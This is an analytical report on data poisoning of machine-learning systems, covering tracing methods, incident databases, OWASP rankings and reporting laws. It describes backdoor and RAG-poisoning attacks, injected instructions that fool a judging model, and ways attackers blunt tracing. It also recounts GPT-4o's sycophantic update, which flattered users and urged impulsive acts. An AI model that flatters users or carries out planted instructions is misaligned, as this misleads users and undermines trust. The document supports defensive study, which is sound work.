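In April 2025, user feedback seems to have helped make a widely used model worse, with no sign of an attack. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

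OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In this kind of training, several reward signals rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their votes probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

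From the outside, this looks rather like the spammers' attack on Gmail, because a model learned from users' feedback and its behaviour moved in one direction. Replaying old prompts on the previous version would have tied the change to the update, but would not have shown whether the votes came from honest users or an organised group. To find that out, an investigator would have to check which accounts had voted and how. OpenAI's account explains what happened without mentioning an attacker.

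The episode also shows why testing one suspected cause at a time can be misleading. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the trouble may have come from combining them. The changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Testing every combination of just three changes would mean training and comparing eight versions of the model. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and does not report such a comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

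### Poison Forensics, step by step

The 37 cents pointed the bank's investigator to certain rows. Without such a clue, trying every possible set of rows is impractical, since even 20 rows have more than a million subsets. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts from a single misclassified input. The investigator also needs the wrong answer, the model with its training procedure, and the full training data, but doesn't need to know the type of attack.

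An older technique, the influence function, estimates how much each training example contributed to an answer. When the researchers tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, its precision (the share of flagged samples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples it flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, they stopped the calculation after 15 days on four graphics processors. They suggest that influence functions do badly because poisoning is a group effect. One poisoned image changes very little, so its contribution is hard to measure.

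Poison Forensics therefore searches for groups:

1. It calculates how each training example affects the model's final layer. More precisely, it takes the gradient of the loss between the model's answer to the example and a "null" answer that gives every class the same probability. Examples that shaped the model in similar ways have similar gradients.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
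3. It makes the model "unlearn" one cluster. Instead of retraining from scratch, it fine-tunes the model to give the null answer for that cluster while still answering the other examples correctly.
4. It gives the altered model the misclassified input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent, and the method discards it.
5. It splits the remaining examples again and repeats the test, until it can no longer split or discard anything. The examples that are left are the suspects.

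With F for the original model, F⁻ for the model after unlearning, x for the misclassified input and y for the wrong answer, the test in step 4 is

> ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where ℓ is the loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in y. In the CIFAR-10 test with BadNets, the average loss was 0.09, equivalent to about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence, because the poison now made up a larger share of what the model had learned. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

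That attack took an average of 3.2 rounds to trace. A clean-label attack called Bullseye Polytope took 10.7 rounds on the same dataset, because its poisoned images were closer to the clean ones.

The method produces a list of suspect training samples, and provenance logs record where those samples came from. If the logs show that nearly all of them arrived in one upload from one supplier, the owner can investigate that supplier or the server that received the files. Without the logs, the owner could delete the suspect samples but would not know how they got in.

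### What the error rates mean for the accused

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering image recognition and malware detection, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. The lowest scores were 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall, against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. At those rates, if an attacker planted 500 poisoned samples, the method would find about 484 of them. It would flag about 492 samples (484/0.984), so about 8 of those flagged would be clean.

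The 16 missed samples may not matter much. In one attack, which used real eyeglasses worn in photographs as the trigger, the researchers removed the poisoned photographs that their method had missed and ran the attack again. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

The 8 clean samples wrongly flagged as poisoned are more serious errors, because each may be traced to a person or a company. If the bank froze every account behind a flagged payment, up to eight honest customers could lose access to their money. A data supplier could lose a contract. Checking how the flagged samples are distributed across accounts would be safer, since 484 rows from three accounts are much stronger evidence than one row from each of eight others. This is only a partial safeguard, because the clean samples may also share a source,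 such as a merchant whose sales happen to resemble the poison.

The researchers warn that an attacker might also exploit the method through a "false flag" attack, in which a carefully designed wrong output leads the traceback to an innocent data provider. They recommend that a person confirm the result before any lasting decision, and note that assigning blame requires reliable provenance. Even then, the provenance log may identify only an account, which someone could have hijacked.

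Attackers who know the tracing method can also make it less accurate. In a test on face recognition, the researchers added clean "helper" images that lay between the poisoned and innocent clusters. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 31 innocent samples along with 500 poisoned ones. (The paper's overview gives the largest loss from any countermeasure as less than 4%, but this one was 5.7 points.) The helper images also weakened the attack itself, reducing its success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

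The method can also report that no poisoning took place. If unlearning either of the first two clusters disrupts the wrong answer, there is no innocent cluster to discard, and the method stops. The team tested this on 2,000 inputs from four evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and the method attributed none of them to poisoning. The result for ordinary errors is encouraging, although zero mistakes in 500 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

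These tests did not include drift, software faults or honest mislabelling. An investigator using this method might be unable to tell a batch of honest labelling mistakes from poisoning, because the method identifies the data responsible for an error but not whether anyone corrupted it deliberately.

The method relies on three assumptions: the attacker poisoned at most half of the training data, the attacker did not tamper with the rest of the training process, and the owner still has all the data. It is designed for neural networks, so the bank could not apply it directly to a random forest, which has no comparable gradients. However, the bank could probably retrain a forest quickly enough to test suspect rows that way.

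Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, in *PIFC-CLD*, report 99% precision and 95% recall with a simpler measure, the distance between the model's internal representations of the training images and of the misclassified image. They tested it only against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. That attack surrounds its target with poisoned images, so distance is an especially good clue to it and may be less useful against other attacks.

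### Models trained by many organisations

Sometimes the investigator cannot look at the training data. In federated learning, participants called clients train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. A hundred banks could build a fraud model this way without showing each other their customers' payments. An investigator with access only to the server would have no payments to examine, and could at best trace an attack to a client.

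Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, presented a method for this, FLForensics, at the NeurIPS conference. During some training rounds, called checkpoints, the server saves the shared model and each client's update. When somebody later finds a misclassified input, the server calculates how strongly each client pushed the model toward the wrong answer:

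> sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here x is the input, y the wrong answer, wₜ the shared model at checkpoint t, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ the update from client i, and αₜ the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the wrong answer less likely, so updates in the opposite direction get positive scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a gradient of (0.4, −0.2) and a step size of 1. A client whose update is (−0.5, 0.1) scores −(−0.20 − 0.02) = 0.22. Another whose update is (0.1, 0.3) scores −(0.04 − 0.06) = 0.02, so the first client pushed the model much harder toward the wrong answer.

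An honest client can also have a high score if it has many examples of class y, because these push the model toward y for every input. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input (even random noise) with the label y. Honest clients with many examples of y score high on both, while malicious clients score high only on the first.

The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It then flags any group whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for the kept groups combined. Suppose one group has 20 attackers who average 10 on s and 1 on s′, and another has 10 honest clients who average 6 on s and 9 on s′. The groups' ratios are 0.1 and 1.5, and the combined ratio is 110/260, or about 0.42, so the method flags only the attackers.

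Under this rule, the method will flag somebody as an attacker whenever any group has a positive average s, even if nobody attacked. This is because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group must be at or below it. The investigator therefore has to establish separately that the wrong answer came from poisoning. Jia and colleagues report that they can adapt FLForensics for this check.

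They tested the method on four image datasets and one of tweets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They report that it accurately traced the malicious clients in three kinds of targeted attack, including in many cases where defences during training had failed. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind their mathematical argument for the method may not hold in practice. They also found that Poison Forensics performs worse on unbalanced training data, which is a concern for the bank because only about one in a thousand of its payments is fraudulent.

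FLForensics also requires planning and storage. If a model has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, one update takes up 40 megabytes, so storing updates from 100 clients at 50 checkpoints takes 200 gigabytes. Keeping the updates also raises privacy concerns, which matter because clients often choose federated learning to protect their data.

### Retrieval stores and memory

An investigator who suspects that a planted document in a retrieval store caused a wrong answer can remove the document and ask the question again, without retraining the model. It is harder to find the document among perhaps millions. The attacker may also have planted several copies, so that the system retrieves another when one is removed.

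*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that traces a wrong answer to the poisoned texts that caused it. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, the tool retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question. A language model then judges whether each text is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The tool removes the texts that are, retrieves replacements, and repeats the check until five texts pass. Across three attacks and three datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

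The researchers then repeat the original question. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. But this conclusion is safe only if the tool has found all the poison.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on four attacks designed to make an assistant refuse to answer. On two datasets, the tool missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned texts, apparently because instructions hidden in those texts misled the language model judging them. After the tool had removed everything it found, the attacks still worked more than half the time, so an investigator who followed the rule about asking again would often have wrongly ruled out poisoning.

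RAGForensics can also flag a document as poisoned when it was written in good faith. For example, an outdated price list will lead an assistant to quote an old price, and the judging model is instructed to ignore whether a text is correct. Removing the list would fix the answer but, as with retraining, would not show that anyone meant to deceive.

The later paper introduces another tool, RAGOrigin, which first determines how far down the search ranking to look. It divides the ranked texts into groups of five and has a language model answer the question from each group separately. It stops once half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first three groups reproduce it and the next three don't, RAGOrigin examines 30 texts.

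RAGOrigin then scores each text on its similarity to the question, on how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and on how likely the text makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the texts into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. In the main tests, with nine attacks and five datasets, it wrongly labeled no more than about 3% of clean texts as poisoned and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. Each trace took about two seconds and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

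Splitting the texts into two clusters always flags one group as poisoned, so RAGOrigin has the same drawback as FLForensics. It also relies on honest reports from users. A dishonest merchant could report a correct fraud warning as false, and the tool would then probably lead the bank to the genuine documents behind the warning.

Sometimes only one sentence in a long document is false. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that uses logged traces to work back from an answer to a retrieved passage, and then to the characters in that passage responsible for the answer. The bank could use this to separate a planted sentence about a merchant from the rest of a useful case note.

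An investigator can run the same test on an assistant's memory by removing the suspect entry and asking the question again. This could show whether one of the promotional links that Microsoft found had changed any answers. Suppose the assistant recommends a company in 17 of 20 fresh conversations with the entry and in 4 of 20 without it. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference. A single conversation of each kind would prove little, because the assistant's answers vary even when its memory stays the same.

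### The training text of language models

Tracing an answer back to a language model's training text is much harder. Poison Forensics took 209 minutes on one machine to trace an attack through 2.6 million face images. At that speed, a billion documents would take about 55 days, and a large language model would need far more computation per document than the face classifier did.

If the attack used a trigger phrase, the prompt log may help the investigator find the poisoned data faster. The investigator can delete parts of the prompt, one at a time, to see which words the bad behaviour depends on, and then search the training text for those words. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, this would quickly have led to the 250 poisoned documents. It would work less well for the ordinary-looking trigger that Hu and colleagues used, since many clean documents might contain similar text. False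 medical articles have no trigger, so the investigator would have to search for the false claim itself in all its different wordings.

### The minimum records

All of these methods depend on records kept before the investigation began. The first four rows of the table apply to any trained model, and the last three to particular kinds of system.

| Record | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
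| The exact input and output, with the time and model version | Replay the error and start a traceback |
| Every model version used, with its code and settings | Find when the error began and check for software faults |
| The rows and labels used to train each version | Compare datasets, unlearn clusters and retrain without suspects |
| The source, time and author of each row, label change and document | Connect suspect samples to an account, supplier or program |
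| For retrieval: the retrieved texts and copies of edited or deleted documents | Rebuild the search and ask the question again without a suspect text |
| For memory: each saved entry and the content that prompted it | Test an entry's effect and find where it came from |
| For federated learning: checkpoints of the shared model and clients' updates | Calculate each client's influence on the error |

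The bank can store each payment once, with its label history and the dates it entered and left the training set, and use these records to rebuild the set for any week without keeping a full weekly copy.

A payment stays in the training set for a year. The last model trained on it is in service for another week, and a victim may then take thirty days to dispute a theft. The bank therefore has to keep its row for about 400 days after the payment, and longer if victims are slow to complain or the investigation takes time. A hash of the dataset takes up almost no space, but it can only confirm that a surviving copy is unchanged and cannot restore deleted rows.

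## What do collections of incident reports show about poisoning?

Organisations usually keep the records needed for a traceback internal, so outsiders have to rely on incident databases to learn how often poisoning happens. These databases don't give a reliable count, partly because of who writes the entries and what they know at the time.

### Who writes the entries

*Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities as they stood on 14 June 2024. Most drew on news reports and research papers. Few took direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports.

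The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs using reports from the public and subject experts. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a tracker that takes the same reports and sorts them with a language-model pipeline, which Arcola AI built and runs. The tracker adds labels but no new incidents, so adding the two totals together would count every case twice.

| Collection | Where reports come from | Who classifies them | What it records about the cause | Entries in June 2024 |
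|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public and expert submissions, often based on news | Editors and annotators | Description in the report, with categories of harm | 691 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language-model pipeline | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment | No reports of its own |
| OECD monitor | News and research papers | Software, at least in part | Whether an AI system led to harm | Over 1,000 |
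| MITRE ATLAS case studies | News and research papers | MITRE | The attacker's steps, and the label "incident" or "exercise" | 22 |

These collections have grown since then, and MITRE has also started a scheme for organisations to share AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues consider it suitable, but want reports to include more about a system's purpose, its suppliers and its existing security measures.

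MIT's labels don't isolate poisoning. About half of the incidents are tagged as intentional, but the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos, and most incidents under "malicious actors" are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In most of these cases, people were probably using AI to harm others rather than attacking an AI system.

The timing label is no better for identifying poisoning. Only 2% of incidents are labeled "pre-deployment", but the thief in the bank example poisons the fraud model before the affected version goes live and causes losses afterward. A classifier that reads a news story about the losses would reasonably choose "post-deployment". MIT reports that its pipeline agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but an expert who read the same story would know no more about the cause.

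### What a search for "poisoning" finds

A keyword search for "poisoning" can return cases of doubtful relevance and miss relevant ones. Bieringer and colleagues cite incident 88 in the AI Incident Database as an example of "search engine poisoning", which may or may not involve a model that learns. Microsoft used "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for links designed to plant entries in an assistant's memory. The search would miss a case that the reporter described only as "manipulated feedback" or "bad training data".

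Category codes avoid some of this, but they change. According to Respan (2026), a vendor's guide to OWASP's list of language-model risks, poisoning was LLM03 in 2023, LLM04 in 2025 and LLM05 in 2026. The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses the 2025 codes, so a researcher who searched it for LLM05, the 2026 code for poisoning, would instead get improper output handling, in which a program uses a model's output without checking it.

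The dataset had 7,725 entries when its publisher announced it on Hugging Face, but its size does not make it a good basis for a count, because it defines incidents broadly. The definition includes published software flaws, research demonstrations and findings from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The dataset also has one entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Adding a new test to garak could therefore add an incident to the dataset without anyone having been affected.

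The dataset lets users separate real-world events from research, and it marks whether an entry is curated, reviewed or automatic. Any count of poisonings should use both filters. The dataset also merges duplicates, which it needs to do because it draws on the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and ATLAS, among other sources. A case that appears in the dataset and in all three of these sources may still rest on one blog post.

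Reading the entries by hand gives a smaller number. Of ten ATLAS cases that involve poisoning or access that could have allowed it, MITRE labels five as exercises and five as incidents. The incidents are Tay, the altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, Clearview's exposed repository, the malicious PyTorch package and the hostile models on Hugging Face. Only Tay and VirusTotal involved someone feeding bad data to a system, and in neither case is there good public evidence that a model changed as a result, so a strict count of confirmed changes to a model would be zero.

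### An error in a machine-written entry

The OECD monitor's entry on Microsoft's findings refers to "over 50 companies", but Microsoft had reported about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry also misclassifies the promotional links as an incident, which matters more to anyone counting incidents. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which it could happen. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that the "harm is realized as Microsoft has tracked actual attempts", which wrongly treats attempts as harm. Microsoft's post showed that companies had tried to influence assistants, but did not report any changed answers.

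A reader could find and correct both errors by checking the press articles linked in the entry, but someone who downloaded the collection and counted the rows labelled "incident" would miss them. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

### OWASP's ranking

OWASP has probably made the largest attempt to test experts' opinions about AI risks against recorded incidents. Earlier editions of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications relied on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, published in August, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. It built classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail.

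The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders explained that a single noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

Data and model poisoning came fifth, down from fourth in 2025. Excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth place to third, which alone would push poisoning down one place. Everything ranked above poisoning in 2025 is still above it, so the drop is not evidence that practitioners became less worried about poisoning.

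Readers also cannot infer much about incidents from poisoning's fifth place, because OWASP's announcement and the accounts by ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti do not give its rank on incident data alone. They do report that prompt injection came first overall but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. The vote and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which came second.

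It would be convenient to work backward from the final ranking to poisoning's place in the incident data. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two places:

> final score = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place in the incident data

Even when the formula is known, fifth place overall is consistent with very different incident records. A risk would score 5 if it came fifth in both the vote and the incident data, fourth in the vote and eighth in the data (3 + 2), or third in the vote and eleventh in the data (2.25 + 2.75).

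OWASP cannot have used this formula. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second in both, would score 2 and take first place. OWASP presumably combined some other kind of score, so nobody can recover poisoning's incident rank from its final place. Its fifth place therefore doesn't show how often poisoning occurs.

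### What the 7,714 records can contain

In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describes the records as "thousands of real-world incidents". But many came from vulnerability databases, which describe flaws in products. The best-known scheme, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each reported flaw a number so that the product's users can look it up, whether or not an attacker has ever used it.

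Poisoning fits badly into a vulnerability database. If a chat program runs any code that a model produces, every customer has the same flaw and the vendor can issue a fix. But if a thief plants 300 payments in one bank's training table, no product has a flaw that other customers need to know about. Vulnerability databases will therefore tend to contain more cases of improper output handling, like the chat program's, than of poisoning, regardless of which attack is more common.

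The sorting may introduce further errors when a category is rare. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 1% of the 6,639 records, or 66, concern poisoning. A classifier that finds 90% of them would get about 60 right. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 6,573 records as poisoning, it adds 66 false ones. More than half of the entries under "poisoning" would then be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time. OWASP's incident counts for rare risks therefore need a published error rate before anyone relies on them.

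OWASP's 2026 list classifies planting an instruction in an assistant's memory as prompt injection, and a tampered model file may fall under supply chain. The count for its poisoning entry would therefore omit some attacks that are data poisoning in the broad sense and include some that are not.

### Do good defences lower the count?

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the count understates the danger because it leaves out the attacks that companies stop.

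The argument is plausible, and it could apply to poisoning as well. But a public count depends on several things at once:

> recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone recognises × share that someone publishes

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts, 10% succeed, victims recognise half of those, and 10% of the recognised cases become public. The database would contain 50 incidents. If better defences cut the success rate to 1%, it would contain 5. It would also contain 5 if the defences stayed the same but victims recognised only 5% of the successful attacks, or if only 1% of the recognised cases became public. The number of successful attacks would be 100 in the first of these three situations and 1,000 in the other two.

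To test for a defence effect, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes. Google had similar data for Gmail, where Bursztein's team could see spammers' campaigns of false reports whether or not they worked. Most companies do not publish such figures.

Comparing well-defended companies with poorly defended ones would not solve the problem either. A company with weak defences probably also has weak logs, so it may suffer more attacks but recognise fewer of them, and its record could show fewer incidents than a careful competitor's.

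Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt-injection techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If so, more attempts should be getting through, which is in some tension with OWASP's own explanation that strong defences keep the count low. Both statements could still be true if companies limit what a fooled model can do, so that fewer successful injections cause damage worth reporting.

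OWASP also interprets its two big disagreements differently, taking a high count for misinformation as evidence that practitioners underestimate the risk, and a low count for prompt injection as evidence that they are defending against it successfully. Either interpretation may be correct, but incident data cannot establish that the defenses are working without separate evidence about attempted attacks.

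A low count of poisoning incidents is more likely than a low count of prompt injections to mean that victims failed to recognise the attack. A successful prompt injection often produces something odd that a user can see. According to Respan's summary of OWASP's poisoning entry, however, a poisoned system usually keeps working and passes routine tests.

### Why poisoning goes missing

The cause is often unknown when someone files an incident report. Journalists and database submitters write about an event soon after it becomes visible, but tracing a bad output to its training data can take weeks. An early entry on the bank's stolen cards would describe a fraud model that missed 40 thefts. If the bank later found the 300 planted payments, the entry would include them only if someone told the database's editors and one of them reopened it.

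Other cases never produce a report because nobody notices a failure. A bank may not distinguish a few extra thefts from its usual losses, and routine retraining can replace the poisoned model before anyone suspects it.

When a company does find poisoning, it has reasons to keep quiet. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the details others need to reproduce an incident, such as the model's parameters and design, may be the company's intellectual property. A bank might also worry about showing other thieves that a few hundred small payments were enough to fool its model. The researchers suggest that companies could identify the exact model version without releasing it, or give the details to a trusted third party.

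Collections based on news are also biased toward incidents that outsiders can see. Reporters could read Tay's tweets, but they would not see a biased fraud score. The many deepfakes in MIT's data fit this pattern, since deepfakes are made for people to watch.

These gaps make the count of real poisonings too low, while databases that label exposed servers, demonstrations and attempts as incidents make it too high. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the two may not cancel out.

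### A more detailed form of report

Bieringer and colleagues propose a taxonomy specifically for attacks on AI systems. They asked twelve experts in AI security, governance and market oversight what an incident report should contain, and combined the answers with fields from existing databases and from model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models. Three of the researchers then tested a draft of the taxonomy on incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed with one another, but differed over the type of harm and whether an incident could also affect other systems.

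The result has 30 fields in five parts:

- Basic details cover the incident's identifier and date, the reporter and the reporter's organisation.
- The system part covers the model, its stage of life, its intended and actual use, and the origin of its data, parameters and code.
- The incident part covers whether testers or real attackers caused the event, its root cause, evidence of malicious intent, the type of attack, who had access, and which protections were in place.
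- The implications part covers broken rules, harm, the effect on security and the risk to other systems.
- An appendix has links to related incidents and space for comments.

The data-origin field is especially useful for investigating poisoning because it records where public data came from and how the developers changed it. The researchers admit that some will find the form too long, and describe it as an ideal that others could cut down to a minimum version.

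Their definition of an incident is less clear. It covers cases where the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system is "actually or potentially affected", which the researchers intend to include vulnerabilities and red-teaming results. But it also requires the event to lead to harm, for example to health, property or rights. If the bank found the planted payments before any theft, the model's integrity would be affected but there would be no harm yet, so the case would meet only the first requirement.

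The form also has only one field for the root cause and no place to state how certain that cause is. This is a problem for poisoning because an investigator may be sure which rows caused an error long before knowing who planted them or why. The sample below applies the main fields to the invented bank and splits the root cause in two. It shows a first report and a later update because the recorded cause changes more than any other entry.

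| Field | First report, 20 September | Update, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Date of incident | 3–18 September | Small payments in March; thefts 3–18 September |
| Model and version | Fraud classifier, September versions | Same fault in every weekly version since April |
| Intended use | Scoring card payments for fraud | No change |
| Origin of data | The bank's payments; labels from disputes, analysts and the thirty-day rule | 300 of the March payments came from six cards used on one phone |
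| Status | Losses in live use; attack on the model not established | Losses in live use; attack on the model suspected |
| **Root cause: confirmed** | The model gave 40 stolen-card payments low fraud scores | The 300 March payments caused those scores, as retraining with and without them showed |
| **Root cause: suspected** | Drift, evasion, wrong labels or poisoning | Someone planted the payments in order to change the model |
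| Malicious intent | Confirmed for the thefts; unknown for the model | Suspected for the model, because the same phone made the March payments and the thefts |
| Type of attack | Unknown | Suspected clean-label backdoor |
| Access | Unknown | Ordinary customer; no sign of access to the database or model |
| Protections in place | Test before release, which the model passed | No change; the test payments did not include the pattern |
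| Harm | $9,600 in refunds | No change |
| Effect on security | Integrity | Integrity |
| Risk to other systems | Unknown | Possible at banks that label undisputed payments as legitimate |

A database that copied the first report and never updated it would record an ordinary model failure. Copying only the word "poisoning" from the update would overstate what the bank knew, because the thief's intention was still only a suspicion. If the database had separate entries for confirmed and suspected causes, a researcher could count the case as one confirmed error caused by data and one suspected poisoning.

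The two dates also let readers see corrections. If investigators later found that the phone belonged to a shop whose employees bought coffee at night, they could withdraw the suspicion and leave the confirmed cause unchanged.

### Asking practitioners

Surveys are a second source, since people who run AI systems may know of cases that never reached a database. OWASP's vote is one example, although voters judge what should worry developers rather than report what has happened to them. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, also distinguishes the vote from the incident record. Voters could rank poisoning highly because they have experienced it, read research papers about it, or remember a striking case like Tay.

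Anonymous reports get closer to actual events. Grosse and colleagues had collected 32 incidents from such reports by 2024. Their collection avoids some of the problems of confidentiality and dependence on news. Bieringer and colleagues single it out for its focus on AI security and refer to it when they write that AI security incidents do not seem to be widespread.

That conclusion may be right for attacks that victims notice, but it is much weaker for poisoning, because people can only report attacks they recognise. If none of 100 surveyed companies reports a poisoning, and every company would have noticed one, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If only ten kept the records needed to notice, the survey effectively covers ten companies, and the limit rises to about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

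A better survey would first ask companies whether they had suffered an unexplained model failure, and whether they could compare their training data from before and after it. Respan recommends that security testers report a risk they did not reach as untested rather than as a pass. The survey should likewise count companies that could not have detected a poisoning as unknown rather than as having had none.

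### Who has to keep logs and report

Laws could produce more complete records than volunteers do, but most reporting duties apply only when there is harm. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and for a period suited to the system's purpose.

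Six months would be too short for the bank, which could delete its early March logs just as the first thefts took place. Article 12 also deals with events during a system's operation, so it is doubtful whether it covers every change to a training table.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. A reasonable likelihood that the AI system was responsible is enough to require a report. But a backdoor that nobody has used would not qualify, because an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

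Article 20 comes closer to covering a dormant backdoor. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed. Whether a backdoor counts as such a risk would depend on what the system does. A backdoor in a medical device would fit this rule more easily than one in a tool that sorts job applications.

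The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The invented bank would probably not have to meet them, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud. Other rules on banks' computer failures could still apply.

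Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. Bieringer and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice, then still a draft, would have providers report the affected models and root causes. These reports could provide good evidence about poisoning in large language models, but this duty also applies only after a serious incident.

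California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with very large amounts of computation. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Unauthorised changes to a model's parameters count only if they result in death or bodily injury. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A backdoor could conceivably cause such deception, but one that makes a chatbot recommend a particular supplier would not meet this definition.

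If the bank found the 300 payments in May, before the first theft, neither law would require it to tell anyone. It could delete the rows and retrain the model without disclosing the poisoning, and no incident database would record it.

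## How well do technical tests and robust training work against poisoning?

Traceback starts from a wrong output, so the bank needs another method to find the 300 planted payments before the first theft. It could test the data before training, test the finished model, or train in a way that limits how far a few rows can change an answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly sorts defences by whether they work before, during or after training.

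### Filtering the training data

The oldest filters remove outliers. The defender measures how far each sample lies from the others with the same label and deletes the most distant ones, assuming that poisoned samples look unusual. Such a filter would catch a $90,000 payment at a coffee machine but miss the thief's small payments, which look like thousands of others.

Some poisoned samples are unusually close together. In beta poisoning, an availability attack from 2021, the attacker blends several real samples of one class and gives the result the label of another class. The blends lie near the middle of the class they came from and form a tight cluster, so a search for isolated points would miss them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four tests based on this pattern. One flags samples unusually close to their neighbours,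 and another flags samples labelled as one class that lie near the average of the other.

Those two tests found every poisoned sample without a false alarm in tasks that separated handwritten 4s from 6s, or photographs of planes from ships. On the more varied CIFAR-100 dataset, they found 96.6% and 98.3% of the poisoned samples. A clustering test did about as well. The fourth test, which compares the labels of near and slightly more distant neighbours, found at least 95% of the poisoned samples, but between 38% and 61% of the samples it flagged were clean.

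These scores are a best case. The poison rate was 20%, and the researchers chose the settings that gave each test its highest accuracy, which a defender can't do without already knowing which samples are poisoned. In the test of closeness to neighbours, a distance threshold between 3 and 5 worked perfectly, but a lower one missed poisoned samples and a higher one flagged clean ones. Gulciftci and Gursoy didn't try attacks designed to evade their tests and leave that to future work.

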